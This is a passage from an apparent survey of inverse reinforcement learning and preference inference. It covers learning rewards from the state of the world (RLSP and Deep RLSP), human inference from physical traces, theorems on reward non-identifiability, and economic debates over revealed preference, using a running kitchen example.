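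RLSP also needs a value for T, the length of time Alice has been active. If T is too small, her one or two actions could have served many goals, and the result is uncertain. If T is too large, the evidence about what to avoid gets stronger, because the vase has survived for longer, but the evidence about what to do gets worse. Two apples in 100 steps would suggest that Alice hardly cares about apples, since she could have picked many more. In the battery room, a T of 100 implies that she waited until the 98th step to supply the train, which no reward function explains well. At worst, performance fell to about the level of the specified reward alone.

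### Sampling the past instead of listing it

RLSP has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Lindner and colleagues' version, Deep RLSP, takes samples instead. It starts from the observed state and runs time backwards with two learned models. An inverse policy guesses which action the person has just taken, and an inverse dynamics model guesses the state in which they took it:

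p(past | s₀, θ) = Π p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, θ) p(sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ)

The software simulates T steps back and adds up the features along the way. It then simulates forwards from the state it has reached, using a policy suited to the current weights, and adds up the features again. The gradient is the backward total minus the forward total, so the weights stop changing when the two totals match. Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The backward run contains an intact vase because it starts from a state with one, but the forward run breaks the vase. This difference lowers the reward for broken vases.

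Features for a complicated world are hard to write by hand, so Lindner and colleagues train a separate network to compress each state into 30 numbers and rebuild the state from them. A single observed state fits too many reward functions for them to take the simpler approach of learning the features and the reward together from it. One such function gives 1 for exactly that state and 0 for every other, which explains the observation perfectly but is useless as a guide to any other situation. One state can help set the weights on features that somebody supplies, but it can't establish which features matter.

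Compression may not be a good source of features either, because the details that help reconstruct a scene may not be the ones people care about. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained software agents to collect apples beside a simulated human who became angry if they took too many. Wichers used 50 labelled examples to train classifiers to tell whether the human was satisfied. The classifiers scored 0.93 when given the agent's internal activity, 0.80 when given the image and 0.60 when given a compressed image, where 0.5 is chance. The score from internal activity fell to 0.79 for agents that lost nothing when the human took apples back. This suggests that agents can learn useful features by having to deal with people, though the evidence comes from one small simulation and the method needed labels.

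Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine. They trained a policy on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP a few states from that policy's runs. The table shows average total reward when Deep RLSP received a single state. The shortcut ignores the past and rewards states that resemble the observed one. GAIL, an imitation method, also received the action and the next state.

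| Task | Policy trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Shortcut | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, where a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, where a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The shortcut does better than Deep RLSP at running. MuJoCo states include the speed of each joint, so a single state already shows that the cheetah is running and in which direction. Deep RLSP does better with the pole, but that result is uncertain because the standard error is 299 over three runs.

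The best evidence for simulating the past comes from a task in which a cheetah balances on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned to do this fairly well from one state, although the cheetah sometimes fell over, and the shortcut produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder. Deep RLSP learned erratic hops from one mid-air state and needed 50 states to match the original jump closely. Lindner and colleagues had to judge these skills by eye.

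They also report that the inverse models were hard to train and that simulating more than ten steps back made the results worse. With some learned rewards, a lightly trained policy showed a reasonable skill, but heavy training made it fall or flip. The demonstrator in these experiments was a policy trained on the same reward that Deep RLSP was meant to recover, so the central assumption, that somebody had been optimising the world, was true by design.

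### What people want but didn't arrange

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An observer would struggle to tell from the room how clean he wants it. At best, an observer who knew about Bob's workload could conclude that he valued tidying less than whatever he did instead.

Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, which it does despite what people do. RLSP would miss this preference because it infers one only where people's actions help explain the state. Shah and colleagues think this gap matters little for household robots but could become important for more capable AI systems.

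Even a correctly inferred reward is awkward to use. Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, describes a "status quo bias" in the inferred reward. Since the method assumes that people have already arranged things as they like, a robot that followed the inferred reward alone would mostly leave everything as it was. But people usually give a robot a task because they want something to change. Shah suggests treating the inferred reward as a starting belief that the robot updates as it interacts with the person. The dissertation also argues that the method is best suited to finding what a robot should not change.

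The state of a home is even harder to interpret when several people live there. A clean rug may be evidence about Alice, who walks around it, or about a flatmate who scrubs it. Lindner and colleagues model only one person, and they expect shared environments to need new algorithms.

### How people read traces

People seem to make this kind of inference without training. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 adults simple maps of rooms with up to three doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs. The participants rated how likely it was that the person who dropped the crumbs had used each door and headed for each goal. The researchers' model has nearly the same form as RLSP:

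p(scene | door, goal) = Σ p(scene | ξ) p(ξ | door, goal)

The term p(ξ | door, goal) gives efficient routes higher probability. The term p(scene | ξ) describes how actions leave traces, and here the crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere along the route. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average ratings, compared with 0.49 for a statistical model that used surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal.

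In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the route they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings, which supports the idea that people reconstruct events rather than use a rule of thumb. In a third experiment, participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been in the room. The model did less well here, with a correlation of 0.76, but still much better than the surface features, which had a correlation of 0.19.

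These correlations measure agreement between people and a model, not accuracy, since nobody had actually dropped any crumbs. The instructions in the first experiment also told participants that each person went directly to one goal, so participants started with the model's main assumption.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review wider evidence that people read the physical world in this way from early childhood. Young children can infer from a picture of a dresser with some drawers open whether the person searching it knew where to look. People also link order with a person's presence, but the link weakens or even reverses when something like gravity could have produced the order. RLSP needs its model of the environment for the same reason, to separate what people did from what would have happened anyway. In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that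 people can also work out what someone did from the praise or blame that person received.

### Where people put things

Recent work on household robots uses the state of a room more directly. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, paid 72 online workers to arrange household objects in places such as pantries and fridges. They removed objects from the 432 finished arrangements to create 110,000 puzzles, in which a model has to put the missing objects where the worker who made the arrangement would. Models that used both the worker's other arrangements and the objects already in place did better than models that used only one.

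The workers were less consistent than the rule-following personas some earlier researchers had used. One put a jar of peanut butter on different shelves but mostly wanted it near the bread. A robot that treated every position as a firm preference would misread a person like this.

These models don't need to simulate the past, because each object is where a worker deliberately put it. In a real cupboard, the jar may be wherever the last guest left it. Even a deliberate placement can have several explanations. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, distinguish four: the object fits the space, the person uses it often, it belongs with related objects, or people would expect to find it there. A planner that used participants' preferences on these four points produced arrangements close to their own. The reason for a placement would matter if Alice moved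 house. If she keeps the salt by the stove because she uses it often, it should stay within reach, but if she keeps it there because it fits the shelf, it could go anywhere it fits.

### Treating behaviour as a choice among options

A walk round a rug and a tidy cupboard seem to be different kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that both are choices, and that an observer can interpret either one by answering two questions. What else could the person have done? And what would each option mean in terms of trajectories? They write C for the set of options and ψ for the grounding function, which maps each option to the trajectories it stands for. The probability of choosing option c is then

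P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))])

where r is the reward of a trajectory, E is an average over the trajectories that an option stands for, and the sum covers every option c′ in C.

| What the person does | The options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have taken | That trajectory |
| Switches a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot stopping there or carrying on |
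| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction they could have given | Any trajectory that fits the words |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state they could have left | Any past that ends in that state |

The last row differs slightly from RLSP, which calculates how often a person acting step by step would have ended up in that state. Jeon and colleagues instead treat the person as if they had picked the state from a list, and they average evenly over the pasts that could have led to it. For Alice's rug, this gives a 65% belief that it matters to her, close to RLSP's 66%. But the even average ignores how often pots drip. If drips were rare, RLSP's answer would fall to 51%, while the other would stay at 65%. RLSP seems better here, because a clean rug is poor evidence of care if almost any crossing would have left it clean.

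The formula also makes it easy to combine evidence by multiplying the probabilities of each choice. This requires the choices to be independent once the reward is known, and evidence from a recording can easily fail that condition. Suppose an observer has a video of the detour and also notices the clean rug in the last frame. Multiplying the probabilities of these two observations would raise the observer's belief that the rug matters from 73% to 84%, but it should stay at 73% because the detour already explains why the rug is clean.

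Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when a person's options are unstated, an observer may misjudge them, as with the stair gate in Alice's kitchen, and so infer the person's reward less accurately. Related work uses many demonstrations to infer which actions people rule out altogether.

### People who are mistaken or inconsistent

People's errors often follow a pattern, rather than being random as assumed so far. An observer who treats them as noise may be very confident in the wrong conclusion. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) therefore infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

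The bias they study is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is better than $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, slightly more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. Someone with these preferences would plan to wait for the $110, then change their mind on day 30 and take the $100.

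Evans and colleagues give the example of a person choosing where to eat. The person sets off towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. Someone who simply wanted donuts would have gone to a closer branch. Under a model that assumes people choose rationally, the choice can only be explained as a random error. Under Evans and colleagues' model, the person may have preferred the cafe but failed to foresee the temptation. Someone who did foresee it might take a longer route to avoid the donut store. But if that route passes a closed noodle shop, the person may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

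In one test, the person went to the donut store twice and to the cafe once. A model without the bias inferred that they preferred donuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe. Of 50 human judges, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split, but it does suggest that people don't simply count visits.

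Other participants explained single trips. When they had already seen the person favour the cafe, they rated explanations based on temptation highest. Without that history, they more often cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences. The model's three highest-scoring explanations matched the participants'. However, human judgement is a limited standard because people can misread each other, and Evans and colleagues list finding alternatives to it as a priority.

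They also assume that the person's preferences are settled and that only beliefs and biases keep choices from reflecting them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead models a learner who tries actions and finds out how rewarding they are, while an observer who sees only the actions revises an estimate of the learner's reward function at each step. Early choices are then partly experiments, so the pan Alice reaches for in her first week in a new kitchen is weaker evidence of what she likes than the one she still uses a year later.

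## The view that behaviour alone can never settle what someone wants

Methods such as RLSP need assumptions about the person as well as evidence. Sceptics think no amount of footage could make these assumptions unnecessary, and they have theorems to support this. Most of the theorems assume that the observer knows Alice's whole policy and exactly how her kitchen works, which is far more than a camera would reveal. Even then, many reward functions fit her behaviour. Some of the differences between them are harmless, but others would change what a robot does in a different kitchen, and a few would make it do the opposite of what Alice wants.

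### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change Alice's choices, because she receives it whatever she does. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best either. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. They also point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently from Alice.

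Scaling the rewards does change how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so an observer who doesn't know β can't tell whether Alice cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as follows. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with 0 for states in which the activity is over. Then, for every step from a state s to a state s′, add this to the reward:

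γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory of three steps, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel. If the activity ends at s₃, then Φ(s₃) is 0 and only −Φ(s₀) remains. If it never ends, the other leftover term shrinks towards zero. Alice can't change where she started, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount, and her choices stay the same.

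Suppose that Alice takes one step to carry the pot to the sink and another to drain it, that draining is worth 10, and that γ is 0.95. We assign a potential of 100 to the state with the pot at the sink and 0 to every other state.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the pot to the sink | 0 | 95 |
| Draining the pasta | 10 | −90 |
| Waiting a step at the sink | 0 | −5 |
| Total for carrying, then draining | 9.5 | 9.5 |
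| Total for carrying, then waiting for ever | 0 | 0 |

With the shaped reward, Alice loves getting the pot to the sink and hates draining the pasta. She drains it anyway, because she loses 5 reward for each step she waits. The two rewards imply that she enjoys very different things, but nobody could tell from any recording of her behaviour in this kitchen which one she has.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, list every reward that fits a given policy. They assume a person who earns a small bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their choices varied, which leads to a formula much like the Boltzmann one. A policy π then fits the reward

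f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for any function v at all, where the sum covers every next state s′. The function v gives the value of being in each state, and the policy leaves it completely open. Counting the unknowns explains why. A kitchen with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 rewards to find. The policy supplies four independent probabilities per state, since the five must add up to 1, and therefore 4,000 facts. That leaves 1,000 unknowns, one for each state.

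*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour leaves rewards undetermined because a person's policy depends only on the differences in value between the actions available in a state, so raising all of those values equally does not change the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and finds that the rewards for steps the person never takes are also undetermined.

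An extra assumption can reduce the possible rewards to one. *Efficient Inference* fixes a convention for the level of the rewards in each state, while *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards with a simple structure. This gives software a definite answer, but the answer's accuracy depends on the assumption.

### Rewards that agree until someone locks a door

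Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in the next. Ng and Russell's theorem from 2000 describes the rewards that fit a perfectly optimal policy. In Amin and Singh's version, a reward R fits the policy π exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities when Alice follows her policy, and P_a holds them when she takes action a instead. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state if she follows her policy. The inequality means she could never do better by departing from the policy for one step. This condition rules out many reward vectors but usually leaves a whole region of them.

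Suppose that Alice can eat in the kitchen, the dining room or the garden, and that she has to go through the kitchen to get between the other two. Each step she spends in the dining room is worth 10 to her and each step in the kitchen is worth 1. An observer doesn't know whether a step in the garden is worth 0 or 6. The table gives the value of each first move from the kitchen, with γ at 0.9, if she does as well as possible afterwards.

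| First move | Garden worth 0 | Garden worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| *All doors open* | | |
| Go to the dining room | 100 | 100 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 91 | 91 |
| Go to the garden | 82 | 88 |
| *Dining-room door locked* | | |
| Stay in the kitchen | 10 | 55 |
| Go to the garden | 9 | 60 |

While the doors are open, an optimal Alice goes to the dining room whether the garden is worth 0 or 6, and if she starts in the garden she comes back in. Her policy in all three places is the same for both values, so watching her for years would not reveal what she thinks of the garden. Once someone locks the dining room, she stays in the kitchen if the garden is worth 0 and goes outside if it is worth 6.

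If Alice were Boltzmann-rational, her behaviour would reveal what she wants sooner. With β at 0.1 and the doors open, she would go to the garden 10% of the time if it were worth 0 and 17% of the time if it were worth 6. An observer could learn from her mistakes, but only if they knew exactly how she makes them.

Amin and Singh call the locked-door kind of ambiguity experimental, because an experimenter can remove it by changing the environment. Constants and scaling are representational, because they affect only how the reward is written down. An experimenter with complete control could offer Alice choices between pairs of places to find which she liked most and least. For each other place, the experimenter would then let her choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best place and the worst, and adjust the odds until she switched. If the garden is worth 6, she will switch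 when the gamble gives her a 56% chance of the dining room and a 44% chance of the kitchen. The number of experiments rises only with the logarithm of the number of places, because each experiment can test many places at once.

Nobody has that much control over a real kitchen, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, when the highest reward was 10.

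Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ enough. They subtract their formula for one environment from their formula for the other, which removes the unknown reward and leaves a set of linear equations for the two value functions. The kitchen with 1,000 states would give 5,000 equations for 2,000 unknowns. Locking one door would not usually make the environments different enough, since nearly all the equations would be the same before and after. Observing behaviour under the same reward but two different discount factors can also work.

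This is a serious reply to the sceptics, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change what anyone does. But the observer must know how the person's choices vary, how each environment works and how much the person discounts the future, and the reward must be the same in both environments. Developers have footage from thousands of kitchens, but mostly of different people, whose rewards may differ. Even one person's reward may change between settings. Alice, for example, may care less about damaging her employer's rug than her own.

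### Ambiguity that does no harm

A robot doesn't need to know exactly which reward is Alice's if all the candidates would lead it to do the same thing. In Skalse and colleagues' formal version of this idea, ambiguity is harmless when any two rewards that fit the data equally well give the same result for whatever the robot has to work out, such as the best policy.

By this standard, a robot that stays in Alice's kitchen can learn a fair amount from her behaviour about what she wants. Skalse and Abate prove that if she is Boltzmann-rational, all the rewards that fit her policy rank every possible policy in the same order. If she is optimal, the rewards that fit her policy all have the same best policies but can rank the others differently. A robot too clumsy to carry out the best policy would then have to guess which of the others she would prefer.

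In practice, ambiguity also needn't prevent useful results. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what drivers want from a route. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The conditions were favourable, since a route shows which turns a driver took and the recommendations were for real roads like those in the data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similarly modest aim for situations with several agents, which is to find a reward that preserves their strategic behaviour rather than recover the exact one. Data from one fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for that.

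The guarantees no longer hold when the robot works in a different environment. The earlier pot drips on the rug in four crossings out of five. Alice's reward may take off 3 each time she carries a pot across, or it may take off 3.75 each time a pot drips. Her average loss per crossing is 3 either way, so she behaves identically. If the robot then carries a pot with a lid, which drips in only one crossing out of 20, the first reward still takes off 3 per crossing, but the second takes off about 0.19 on average. Using the earlier values of 6.0 for the detour and 6.6 for crossing before any penalty, the robot will go round the rug with the first reward and straight over it with the second.

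Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible outcomes of a step, s′, without changing the average. They prove that wherever the chances of those outcomes differ in the new environment, the average reward the robot has learned for a step could be any number. Skalse and Abate add that a difference in a single state is enough to remove the guarantee that the robot will learn the right policy. Both findings rely on allowing a step's reward to depend on its outcome, but that seems a natural way to represent caring about drips.

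A different discount factor causes a similar problem, because potential shaping cancels only for the γ used to construct it. The shaped reward in the pasta example used 0.95. With that reward, a robot that discounts at 0.9 would get a return of 14 from carrying the pot to the sink and draining it, but 50 from carrying it there and waiting forever, so it would stand at the sink holding the pot.

These are worst cases. Software that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 100. But the theorems show that the behaviour doesn't rule such rewards out, so if the software avoids them, it does so because of that bias.

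### When nobody knows how rational the person is

In all of these results, the observer knows how Alice turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

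It follows that any reward function fits any behaviour, because for any reward we can choose a planner that turns it into what Alice does. Armstrong and Mindermann identify three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit her behaviour perfectly but are useless as explanations. In these pairs, R_π gives a reward of 1 for whatever action Alice takes and 0 for every other action. The table compares the three pairs with a sensible explanation and its mirror image.

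| Pair | What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R), a sensible explanation | Drained pasta and a clean rug | Fairly well, with ordinary human mistakes |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | She would do the same things whatever she wanted |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she is doing at each moment | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing exactly what she is doing | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
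| (−p, −R) | Undrained pasta and a dirty rug | She goes wrong as reliably as the sensible Alice goes right |

The last pair yields π because Armstrong and Mindermann define a negative planner as one that treats each reward as if it were the opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). When the reward is also negated, the two reversals cancel, and (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Changing the environment helped with the locked door, but it doesn't help here, because if the sensible pair correctly predicts what Alice will do in every kitchen, its mirror image does too.

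A robot might try to hedge by choosing a policy that is tolerable whatever Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward:

Reg(π, R) = V\*_R − V^π_R

Here V\*_R is the value of the best policy under reward R, and V^π_R is the value of π under R. For any policy the robot chooses, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward. Let R be the reward with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and let M be that gap. If the robot's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it falls short by M − x under −R. At least one of these shortfalls is M/2 or more. Alice's behaviour fits both R and −R, so the robot can't rule out either.

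### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any pair that fits can also produce Alice's policy, by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore always about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The mirror image is about as simple as the sensible explanation, since it needs only two extra minus signs.

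A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. A degenerate pair needs only a list of what she does. This is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational, between cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone who already knew which pair was sensible could design a language in which that pair had the shortest program.

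Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Nobody believes, for example, that Alice wants a dirty rug and keeps failing to get one. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly others pursue it. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

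A weak assumption, such as that people usually do better at getting what they want than they would by acting at random, would be enough to rule out the mirror image. It wouldn't settle harder cases like Bob the smoker, though knowledge from outside the recording might help. Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves that possibility open, but it undermines the hope that a sufficiently powerful algorithm could work out people's values from footage without any assumptions about the people in it.

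### How accurate the model of the person has to be

In practice, developers make assumptions about people that are partly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors the standard models can tolerate. Suppose developers assume that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. If they only need to find the best policy, this assumption can be wrong in almost any way, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other in every state. If they need to rank all policies correctly, they can be wrong only about β. If they instead assume she is optimal, no error is tolerable. None of the standard models can tolerate errors about the discount factor or how the environment works, and none meets Skalse and Abate's conditions for coping with small, arbitrary changes to the person's policy.

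Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* shows that when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the inferred reward can still be very wrong. But Hong and colleagues construct this case by making the person differ from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which they think is unlikely to happen by chance.

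Their main result is a limit on the error. Let θ\* be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ the numbers the software infers. Then, on average over datasets,

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

The term on the right measures how far the assumed policy, π̃, is from the person's real one, π\*, in the states the person visits. Halving this difference halves the limit. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails, but it was compatible with most of the biases they tested.

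They also calculate how much a wrong discount factor can increase the difference between the policies, but their formula is too loose to be reassuring in ordinary cases. With five actions, rewards of up to 10, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it allows a difference of 1,000. For comparison, someone who always takes the same action differs by only 1.6 from a model that picks among the five at random.

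The experiments are more convincing. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were too short-sighted or who overestimated their control, and found that small errors in the model of a person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The software had to infer the pad's location from these attempts, and its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate.

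Both sets of results can be right because they concern different problems. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were correct, and in their experiments the software has only one number to find. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and ask for a guarantee. If a developer already knows that Alice wants the pot put down somewhere and only needs to know where, an approximate model of her is probably good enough. Working out everything she cares about in the kitchen is much closer to the problem Skalse and Abate describe.

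### What video makes harder

Nearly all these theorems assume that the observer knows which actions the person took, but a video doesn't label them. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. Someone out of shot may be using the remote control, or the television may be broken.

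Suppose that when Alice's kitchen door is open, it has closed by the next frame 30% of the time. She may push it 30% of the time and always succeed, or she may push it every time and succeed on 30% of her attempts. The video shows only the combined result,

p(o′ | o) = Σ p(o′ | o, a) π(a | o)

where o is what the camera sees now, o′ is what it sees next, and the sum covers every action a. Schur proves that one person's footage can't, in general, separate the two parts. Without them, the observer has neither Alice's policy nor a reliable account of how the kitchen works, and Skalse and Abate found that the standard models can't cope with errors about the environment.

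Footage of several people can help. If the same door closes 30% of the time when Alice is there and 70% of the time when her flatmate is, a draught can't explain the difference. Schur proves that if the footage is labelled by person and the people behave differently enough, we can recover both the actions and their effects, though not the names of the actions. There must also be at least as many people as actions, and each person must affect what happens next only through their actions. That last condition could hold in a shared workplace, but it would fail in a collection of home videos, where everyone has a different door. Even when the method works, it recovers only what people did and what followed, which leaves all the ambiguity about why they did it.

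People also see things that the camera doesn't. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use almost the same formula for choices as IRL researchers but interpret it differently. In the economists' models, each action has a value Q(s, a) plus a further amount ε(a) that the person knows and the observer doesn't. The person always chooses the action with the highest total. If ε follows an extreme value distribution, the choices look random to the observer and have exactly the Boltzmann form. So if Alice carries the pot across the rug one time in three, she may be making a mistake, or she may have a good reason each time, such as a child standing in the way. A robot should try to learn her reasons without copying her mistakes, but it can't tell which they are from how often she crosses the rug.

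The most basic difficulty is that no set of clips fully specifies a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Cao and colleagues show how to estimate it from a recording, but their estimate becomes exact only if the person takes every action in every state infinitely often. Skalse and colleagues find that if the person behaves optimally, the recording leaves the reward almost unconstrained in states the person never visits. Developers can cover more states by pooling footage of thousands of people, but the pooled policy may not match any individual's. If half always go round the rug and the other half always walk across it, the pooled footage looks like one person with little preference between the two routes.

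## The view that choices express more than preferences

Even if an observer got past every obstacle in those theorems, including the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and recovered the one that predicts what Alice would do in any kitchen, some economists and philosophers would doubt that it showed what she values. She may go round the rug because she promised her flatmate she would, although she doesn't mind drips and would rather walk straight across. The recovered reward function would include a penalty for crossing the rug. It would predict her behaviour correctly but misdescribe what she cares about, so a reward function might be the wrong kind of thing to look for.

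### Defining preferences by choices

The opposing idea, that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, comes from economics. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces it to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to rid economics of utility because economists widely thought it couldn't be measured. He wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices. By 1950 Hendrik Houthakker had added enough restrictions to recover everything the older utility theory implied about demand, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they haven't observed, much as IRL uses a reward function.

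All of this requires choices to be consistent. The weakest condition that *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses is Chernoff's: if someone chooses x and rejects y from a menu of options, adding more options should never make them choose y. The weak axiom of revealed preference extends this to any other menu containing both. The congruence axiom also covers chains of choices, so Alice would break it by taking the steel pot over the copper one, the copper over the enamel, and the enamel over the steel. Someone's choices satisfy the congruence axiom exactly when a single ranking of the options explains all of them.

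Boltzmann-rational models allow for mistakes. But as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, these models keep a similar condition, that adding an option never changes the relative odds of choosing the others.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen has examined the link between choice and preference since at least *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). His best-known counterexample is about a guest at a dinner table. When the basket holds one apple, the guest politely takes nothing. When it holds two, the guest takes one. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, then

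C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

The guest takes nothing rather than the last apple, but takes that same apple when a second one is available. This violates even Chernoff's condition, because taking nothing was still an option. Few people would call the guest confused, since taking the first apple no longer deprives anyone of the last one.

A Boltzmann model fits the guest's behaviour poorly. Suppose an observer sees each situation equally often, the guest never varies, and the model treats the two apples as equally good. The best-fitting model assigns the guest's actual choice a probability of only 59% in each situation. It describes someone who slightly prefers taking nothing to taking an apple and often makes mistakes, but the guest likes apples and has made no mistakes.

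In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that the idea of judging consistency from choices alone is "essentially confused". To know whether two choices conflict, an observer needs to know something about the person's objectives, values or norms.

A menu can also provide information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home on hearing that cocaine is also on offer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this from the case of the apple, because we can describe the guest's concern about what sort of host they are visiting without mentioning the menu, while the rule against taking the last apple makes no sense without it.

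### Two ways to make the guest consistent

Sen's guest becomes consistent if we describe the options more finely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options, and the guest ranks one of two apples first, nothing second and the last apple third. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, offer a different repair. They keep the original options but add a list, N, of the choices that a norm rules out:

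N = {({x, y}, y)}

This entry means that the guest is not allowed to take y when the menu is {x, y}. A choice then only needs to be the best of the permitted options. The two repairs fit the same behaviour but imply different things about what the guest wants.

| What is in the basket | What the guest does | With finer options | With a list of forbidden choices |
|---|---|---|---|
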